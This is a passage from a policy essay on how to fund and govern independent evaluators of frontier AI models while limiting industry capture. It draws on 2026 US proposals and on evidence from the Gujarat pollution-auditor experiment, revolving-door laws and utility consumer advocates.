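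The comparison with FINRA is weakest on funding. FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, while the new body might have six. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that an enlarged US testing centre would cost up to $155 million a year to run. If six companies split a budget of $150 million equally, each would pay $25 million. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but it would be a sixth of the body's income, a larger share than Washington Mutual provided to the Office of Thrift Supervision.

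Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who thinks its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but didn't use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved the label, though it advises law firms that bring securities cases and so isn't neutral.

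### The Treasury's version

The Trump administration was working on a similar idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In July the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but President Trump hadn't yet seen it. It would have given a larger part in setting safety standards to AI companies and to Wall Street firms that were worried about cyberattacks. It was unclear who would pay or what the tests would cover.

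The companies had a reason to like the plan even if it didn't weaken oversight. The administration had just restricted Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's without following any settled procedure, and both companies considered this excessive. A predictable regulator might have suited them better, even if it was fairly strict.

Officials then circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation, but the order stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). In September Bessent said the government wouldn't serve as a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Any official test risks providing such a shield, because a company whose model passed and later caused harm could cite the result in court.

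The administration instead produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. By early December the administration still hadn't set up the regulator that Bessent helped to design.

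### An agency that could block a model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would give the government more power than Hassabis would. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* sums up Amodei's idea as an FAA for AI that could block releases from the agency's first day. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June is more tentative. It calls for some way to block or deter dangerous models and lists options for policymakers to combine.

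Under the framework, developers would test their own models and publish the results. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report, question the company and publish a review. If something was wrong, a government agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

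One of the suggested safeguards would make the agency depend heavily on other people's judgment. It could act if a company hadn't published its reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, biased, or lacked time or access. It could also act if the company's own assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe. But it couldn't act on its own view of the risk, so if the company and a qualified evaluator both called a model safe, the agency would have no grounds to stop it even if its staff disagreed.

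The choice of evaluator would therefore matter a great deal, and Anthropic proposes several ways to keep evaluators independent:

- Money could come from the government or from a common industry fund, so that no evaluator relied on one developer.
- Evaluators would have to disclose conflicts of interest, and might have to wait before taking a job with a developer.
- The government could rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and assign the best ones at random, which would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one.

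A government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself. In that case, the industry fund would be a temporary way to pay for expertise the government lacks.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier of AI. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, government agencies or private testers they license would test the models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. The power to block training goes well beyond the June framework, whose penalties concerned models that a company had released or wanted to release. Parekh describes this power as close to a licence to train. Amodei also wants a defined procedure for such decisions, so that they aren't arbitrary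 or secret.

The FAA is also a cautionary example, because it had the power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX but knew too little to use that power. An AI agency would need enough experts to know when to block a release.

Congress has been slow to pay for such experts. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to put CAISI, as the US testing centre was then called, into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would also keep industry money out of the centre's budget. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre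 could hire.

### Separating the payer from the tester

Two other plans would use industry money but try to limit its influence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from AI companies and decide which auditor examines which company. Auditors would then have no reason to please a company to get hired again. Researchers have tested this kind of assignment on pollution auditors in India.

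The fee scheme is weak because companies would choose whether to join. A company that disliked its auditor could presumably leave, or never join. The clearinghouse would remove a company's influence over one particular auditor, but the companies together could still threaten the clearinghouse's income. A compulsory fee would solve this, though Congress would have to impose it.

The other plan divides the work by how easily money could distort it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argue that AI companies should not fund decisions about what counts as "safe" or "tested". They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that pay for their own credit ratings. AI companies would instead pay for shared testing tools that every evaluator could use, perhaps through an engineering body such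 as MLCommons. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, the parent agency of the US testing centre.

This resembles the better feature of the Huawei arrangement, in which the company paid for the laboratory but British officials approved the test programme. It probably wouldn't remove the companies' influence completely, because whoever builds the tools affects what is easy to measure. Evaluators may neglect a danger that the shared equipment can't test for.

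Nguyen and colleagues also raise a problem that FINRA never had. A body with early access to every company's unreleased models would be a major target for spies, and some of its findings would be too dangerous to publish. Officials might then classify so much that outsiders couldn't tell whether the body was lenient.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who governs | Who writes the tests | Who can block a release |
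|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Mostly industry | A board with independent experts, under federal oversight | The body, at first in consultation with the companies | Nobody at first, later the body |
| Bessent | Unclear in July 2026 | A new regulator that reports to the SEC | Unclear, with industry input | Unclear |
| Anthropic's June framework | Government or a common industry fund | A government agency | Developers and independent evaluators | The agency, possibly only through a court |
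| Federation of American Scientists | Companies that opt in | A federal clearinghouse | Accredited auditors, who must meet minimum standards | Nobody, under its main recommendations |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Neutral funders for standards, companies for shared tools | Possibly a FINRA-style body under the SEC | Standard-setters who take no industry money | Not settled |
| House bill on CAISI | Taxpayers | The Commerce Department | The centre | Nobody |

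### Fees already in law

The European Union already charges large technology companies for their supervision. The Digital Services Act, its law on online content, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay the European Commission an annual fee for supervising them. The fees cover the Commission's estimated costs, and each company's share depends largely on its number of users. No company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income.

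Because of that cap, a company that makes no profit pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that this left other companies to pay more than their share. The same rule would work badly for AI, where a developer can report large losses because it spends heavily on new models. A fee based on computing power or research spending would fit the cost of supervision better.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court and won on a narrow point in September 2025. The EU's General Court ruled that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a general rule, known as a delegated act, rather than in decisions addressed to individual companies. The court left the fees in force for up to a year so the Commission could correct this. So companies can't withdraw from a compulsory fee, but they can sue over how the regulator calculates it. A legislature can reduce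 that risk by writing the formula into the law.

New York may be the first American state to charge AI developers for overseeing them. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an office for large frontier developers within the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already bills banks and insurers for their supervision, and the amended act appears to let it bill AI developers for the new office. Unlike the clearinghouse's fees, this levy would be compulsory, but still only a handful of companies would pay it.

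### Rules that suit the biggest companies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. In October 2025 he had already accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

Safety testing has large fixed costs, which the biggest companies can afford most easily. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion, but more than 8 per cent at one with revenue of $600 million. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. Stigler would have expected established firms to welcome such a barrier.

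The companies could also gain by helping to write the first tests, because a newcomer's model would then have to pass tests that its competitors helped to design. Hassabis suggests that the standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. That might be a sensible precaution, but it would give an industry-funded body the power to slow its members' output, which is one of the powers of a cartel. A slowdown would favour whoever was ahead at the time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

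Both executives would exempt smaller developers. Hassabis's rules would apply only to frontier models, and his board would include open-source representatives. Anthropic's rules would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These limits address most of the concern about startups but don't fully address the concern about competition, because a company would come under the rules just as it becomes a serious rival.

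Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture when it argues for regulation, and replies that the company has tried to put prudence before profit. His motives are hard to check, but some of his proposals would be odd choices for a company that only wanted protection. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to shield AI companies from lawsuits. An established firm would usually prefer a single national rule and legal immunity.

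Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires more than a motive, and Congress hasn't adopted these proposals, so there is no policy change to judge yet. Sacks is also inconsistent if capture is his main concern. Kahn reports that Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's plan and preferred it to direct government regulation. But a body funded by a few companies seems easier for them to capture than a federal agency.

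### Who controls the regulator after *Slaughter*

In 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court decided the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026. Gadinis (2026) writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House.

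Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concludes that any federal AI regulator would answer to the president, including Bessent's regulator and the office proposed by Senate Republican leader John Thune, which could block a model's release. Gadinis writes that Bessent's regulator would report to a Treasury official, while the July news report named the SEC, but the president could dismiss the people in charge in either case. The White House had already removed a director of the US testing centre partly because of hostility towards Anthropic. With the power to block models, a president could punish a disliked company or approve a friendly company's dangerous product.

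He prefers written standards and independent auditors, as in accounting. The accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it much like a club for over 25 years. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, a new board replaced it. The new board's full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Securities regulators later gained a veto over who sits on the board but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use its standards.

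This history suggests that a body can begin under industry control and become more independent if a powerful regulator insists, but the change took decades. Accountants also had established ways to measure profits and debts, whereas Nguyen and colleagues stress that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". An auditor can confirm that a company followed a written standard, but the model may still be dangerous if the standard requires the wrong tests.

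Anthropic's proposal guards against political abuse mainly by requiring the agency to prove its case in court and to treat equally capable models alike. This would protect a company from a hostile president, who can't dismiss federal judges, but it wouldn't protect the public if the president told the agency not to sue. The Federation of American Scientists cites the *Slaughter* ruling as a reason to rely on private auditors under federal oversight. That would keep officials out of individual audits, but the clearinghouse that accredits the auditors would be a federal body, and a president who controlled it could influence which ones it accredited.

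Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and some senators are preparing a broad AI bill, but Parekh notes that it would need the president's signature. State laws don't need his signature, and because the *Slaughter* ruling concerns his power over federal officials, he can't dismiss the people who run New York's new office. They answer to the state's governor, who could also put political pressure on them, but a company or a president would have to win over each state separately.

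## Which safeguards have been shown to work

Most of the 2026 proposals for AI oversight include some protection against industry influence, such as a common fund for evaluators or a waiting period before they can join a developer. These ideas are plausible, but few have been properly tested. The best test was in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists and the state's pollution regulator changed how factories got their environmental auditors.

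### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because ordinary inspections weren't enforcing the pollution limits. Each year, a plant that could pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that filed no report risked closure. To encourage honest audits, the court required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certification for a false report. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor.

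*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that nobody trusted. Plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, and some audits reportedly cost as little as $200. Taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost roughly $800 at a textile mill, the most common kind of plant in the study. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

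The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor, so no money came from the plant.
- The fee was fixed in advance at about $900, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
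- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half got about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter got $700.

Near the end, the engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant fell just under the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit, compared with about 5 per cent under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one,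 so the improvement didn't come from attracting better auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account from the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28 per cent reduction. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped.

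The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board issued a closure warning or cut the plant's power in over 70 per cent of cases. When pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent. Honest auditing made faults more likely to be detected everywhere, but plants responded only where the board was likely to act.

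### Why the changes are hard to separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected the changes to depend on one another. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Without checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. And if plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency can win an auditor business, which counteracts the checks.

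Two findings offer clues about the separate effects. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but there was no similar jump under the old system. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a surprise check reported more accurately at their old-system plants. Both suggest that auditors respond when someone measures their accuracy, but neither comes from a randomised comparison.

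The researchers tentatively estimated that, per plant, the reform cost $1,300, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and produced benefits worth $7,300. The benefit estimate relies on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### After the experiment

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither officials nor plants can choose, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL doesn't mention repeat checks or accuracy bonuses in its description of the statewide scheme. If the board dropped them, the experiment's results may not apply to the statewide scheme.

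Later evidence is discouraging. *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor (CAG), examined audit reports on 26 plants, including power stations and refineries, for 2017 to 2019. Some readings didn't match those from the board's inspections or from automatic monitors. Only six reports estimated the plant's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board hadn't raised the missing figures with the auditors, and the public couldn't see the reports. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts. Mismatched readings don't prove dishonesty, since pollution varies from day to day. These plants were also mostly much bigger than those in the experiment. But the board wasn't making full use of the audits.

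India issued national rules for environmental auditors in August 2025. The rules require random assignment, but some clauses refer to audits that a project's owner assigns (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). The ministry left fees to later guidelines. According to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), almost half the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, and a former head of one board warned that the authorities would still have to act on whatever auditors found. A government can copy random assignment more easily than it can fund the checks and enforcement that made it effective in the experiment.

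Gujarat may also have been an unusually good place to try this. 3ie, a funder of the study, credits the state's history of court supervision and citizen activism, and the fact that even industry agreed the old system had failed.

### What carries over to AI testing

The Gujarat experiment is most relevant to private evaluators whom AI companies select. The proposed clearinghouse for AI auditors would copy the experiment's main features, but companies could choose whether to join. Gujarat's plants faced closure if they filed no audit. Gujarat's central fund was also financed with money raised for the study, not by a levy on industry. An industry fund should give individual auditors much the same incentives, but the experiment couldn't show whether the firms together would put pressure on whoever ran the fund.

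A central fund would change little for AISI and CAISI, because taxpayers already pay their staff. For them, a law that compels access would be the equivalent of an auditor that a plant can't refuse.

Random assignment also works best with many auditors. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, but only a few organisations can test frontier models, and some of them already work with several developers. Auditors need time to learn a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields, an auditor might need to stay with a firm for more than a year.

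Repeat checks seem the easiest part to borrow. A second team could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same model, without telling the evaluator in advance which ones. This would expose careless or invented results. It would help less when a test is badly designed, because both teams would miss the same danger. In Gujarat the engineers could compare a reading with a legal limit, but AI testers have no agreed limit for most of what they measure.

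### Waiting periods for departing staff

A cooling-off rule bars officials from certain kinds of work for a set period after they leave government. States typically make politicians wait one to two years before lobbying, although Florida makes them wait six, according to Northwestern IPR's *From Politician to Lobbyist*. The reasoning is that a former official's contacts lose value over time.

*What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) is the best study of how these laws affect regulation. It examines electricity prices, which state utility commissions help to set, between 1960 and 1996. States introduced their laws in different years, so those with a law could be compared with those that did not yet have one. The laws covered public employees in general and almost never mentioned utility commissioners, so states probably didn't pass them because of electricity prices.

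Prices for households and shops didn't change measurably. Industrial customers paid 5 to 9 per cent less for about four years, and then the effect disappeared. This may overstate the benefit, because industrial prices were already an estimated 3 to 4 per cent lower in the years just before the laws passed, though those differences could be due to chance.

Law and Long suggest that industrial customers gained because they could still hire former commissioners and the utilities couldn't. If so, the laws partly replaced the utilities' influence with that of their industrial customers. If an AI institute barred its staff from joining developers, the staff might likewise become more attentive to investors or large corporate users of AI.

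Revolving-door laws also have drawbacks. Law and Long traced 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those barred from later working on their old cases had served about three years less than the others, when the average was under seven years. They were also much less likely to move to the private sector. In *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, Law and Long (2011) found that commissioners under such laws also had less expertise. The sample is small, and states with these laws may differ in other ways. But in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem among politicians, with fewer new candidates running for state legislatures after the laws took effect.

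This deterrent effect could be severe for an AI institute, because the developers are the main employers of the people it needs to recruit. Even a ban limited to companies whose models a person has tested could rule out most of the industry after a year or two of testing. A short paid waiting period would probably deter fewer recruits, though none of these studies tested one.

### Rotation

Moving examiners between firms is meant to stop them from growing too close to any one firm, but rotation alone may not be enough. Under Gujarat's old system, a three-year limit on auditing the same plant didn't prevent widespread false reporting, probably because the plant chose the next auditor.

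Evidence from American bank supervision is more encouraging but indirect. State and federal examiners alternated, and some banks tidied up their accounts when the stricter federal examiners were about to take over. But all the banks studied were under this arrangement, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse supervision would have been without it.

When a regulator rotates its examiners, each new one has to learn the firm's systems from scratch, and cooperation may suffer. In 2002, when Congress was rewriting the rules for company auditors, three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation, but Congress didn't adopt it. An AI institute might change the lead tester for each developer every two or three years and keep the rest of the team in place. With a very small staff, even that could leave nobody who knows a company's models well.

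### Better pay

Higher pay might make officials less willing to risk their jobs by doing favours, and it might help a regulator compete with firms for skilled people. Most of the evidence concerns the first effect. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. Similarly, in their own study, audit firms that earned more at plants under the new system still under-reported pollution at plants under the old one, so the extra income didn't make them honest in general.

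There is less evidence on whether better pay keeps regulators in their jobs. In Law and Long's small sample, commissioners with higher salaries relative to local incomes didn't stay significantly longer, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. These commissioners were also appointed or elected for fixed terms, and may care less about salary than a software engineer does.

Paying 50 specialists an extra $100,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which is half of CAISSI's regular budget but a small sum for a government. An institute could also copy Gujarat's bonus by rewarding testers whose findings a second team confirms. It would have to reward accurate reports of safe behaviour too, or testers might exaggerate the dangers.

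### A seat for the public

In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding a public-interest group as a third party to the dealings between a regulator and a firm. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. If the regulator favoured the firm, the group would see it and could object. Other groups could compete for the role, so a group that grew too close to the industry could be replaced.

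This is much more than the FDA gives patient and consumer groups, which it consults separately while it negotiates with the industry. A reply, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argued that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimated how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals probably wouldn't make regulation serve the public better. Laffont and Tirole's model also gives a reason for caution, because in it environmentalists can sometimes gain from a regulator's silence.

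The safeguard that has come closest to a large trial is the American consumer advocate, an independent body with the authority and money to represent utility customers before state regulators and courts. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) found that 31 states created one in the 25 years after 1970.

Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, studied reviews of electricity rates between 1980 and 2007. Utilities had fewer reviews in states with a consumer advocate, perhaps because they put off asking for increases they would have to defend. Commissions in those states allowed shareholders a return 0.45 percentage points lower. Fremeth and colleagues equate this to a reduction of $7.9 million a year, or 3.7 per cent, in the average utility's operating income. Households paid less relative to other customers. RMI, an energy research organisation,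 cites a 2013 study that estimated a saving of $42 a year on the average household bill in some states where advocates had intervened.

States that create an advocate may already be tougher on utilities. Fremeth and colleagues adjusted for differences between states, but they couldn't assign advocates at random. A lower return can also harm the public, because a utility that earns too little may neglect its network. But commissions have generally allowed higher returns than financial theory justifies, so the reduction probably benefited the public. It was about as large as the reduction that followed a day of finance training for commissioners.

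Advocates need their own money and staff. Katz and Schneider (2023) describe how advocates' work has spread from formal rate cases to working groups, task forces, legislative hearings and press conferences. An industry with many lawyers can attend all of these more easily than a small public office.

Electricity customers share a clear interest in lower bills. It is harder to say whom an AI advocate would represent, because the same model could help one group and endanger another, and people disagree about how much risk to accept. Secrecy is another obstacle. An advocate couldn't do much without seeing the evidence that companies redact, so they would need security clearance and a duty of confidentiality. They could then tell the public that they disagreed with a decision, even if they couldn't fully explain why.

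### Safeguards supported only by cases

The evidence for several other safeguards in this history comes from individual cases with no comparison group. Each case can show that a safeguard is workable or has a gap, but not how much difference it made.

The FDA's funding floor protects the amount of public money but not its share of the budget, so a floor for an AI institute should cover both. The right to publish let British officials criticise Huawei and let METR criticise Anthropic, though with redactions. But the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so a right that binds only the companies isn't enough.

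The yearly audit of Huawei's laboratory covered its independence but not the quality of its tests, and an AI institute would need someone to check both. The strongest evidence for keeping a core of in-house experts is the FAA's inability to follow what Boeing's designees were approving. The safeguard with the weakest support is public funding for training courses. It would remove the donors, but the study of judges couldn't test whether that matters.

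The table grades all these safeguards. AI institutes are too few and too new for a comparison like the one in Gujarat, so the last column is a judgment based on other industries.

| Safeguard | Channel it protects | Kind of evidence | What it would mean for an AI evaluation institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central fund, fixed fee and repeat checks together | Fees, delegated checks | Experiment, but only as a package | Assign private evaluators to developers, pay them from a compulsory levy, and have a second team rerun some tests |
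| Cooling-off rules | Staff | Comparison: a small, temporary benefit and signs of harm to recruitment | A short, paid wait before joining a company whose models the person tested |
| Rotation | Staff, access | Argument, indirect comparison, and a case where it failed alone | Change the lead tester for each developer every few years and keep the rest of the team |
| Competitive pay | Staff | Comparison from hospital purchasing, with very little on regulators | Pay specialists outside normal civil service scales and check their work |
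| Publicly funded advocate | Fees, access | Comparison between states | A cleared advocate who sees unredacted reports and can challenge decisions |
| Private public-interest groups with full access and standing | Fees, access | Argument | A right to take part in talks with developers and to go to court |
| Funding floor | Fees | Case | A minimum public share of the budget, as well as a minimum amount |
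| Right to publish | Access, test facilities | Cases | A legal right to publish and to disclose redactions, binding on both companies and government |
| Independence audit | Test facilities | Case | A yearly outside check of money, management and the quality of the tests |
| In-house expertise | Delegated checks, access | Case, from a failure | Enough staff to repeat a company's tests and write secret ones |
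| Publicly funded training | Training | Argument, with no direct comparison | Courses that the institute designs and pays for, even when company engineers teach them |
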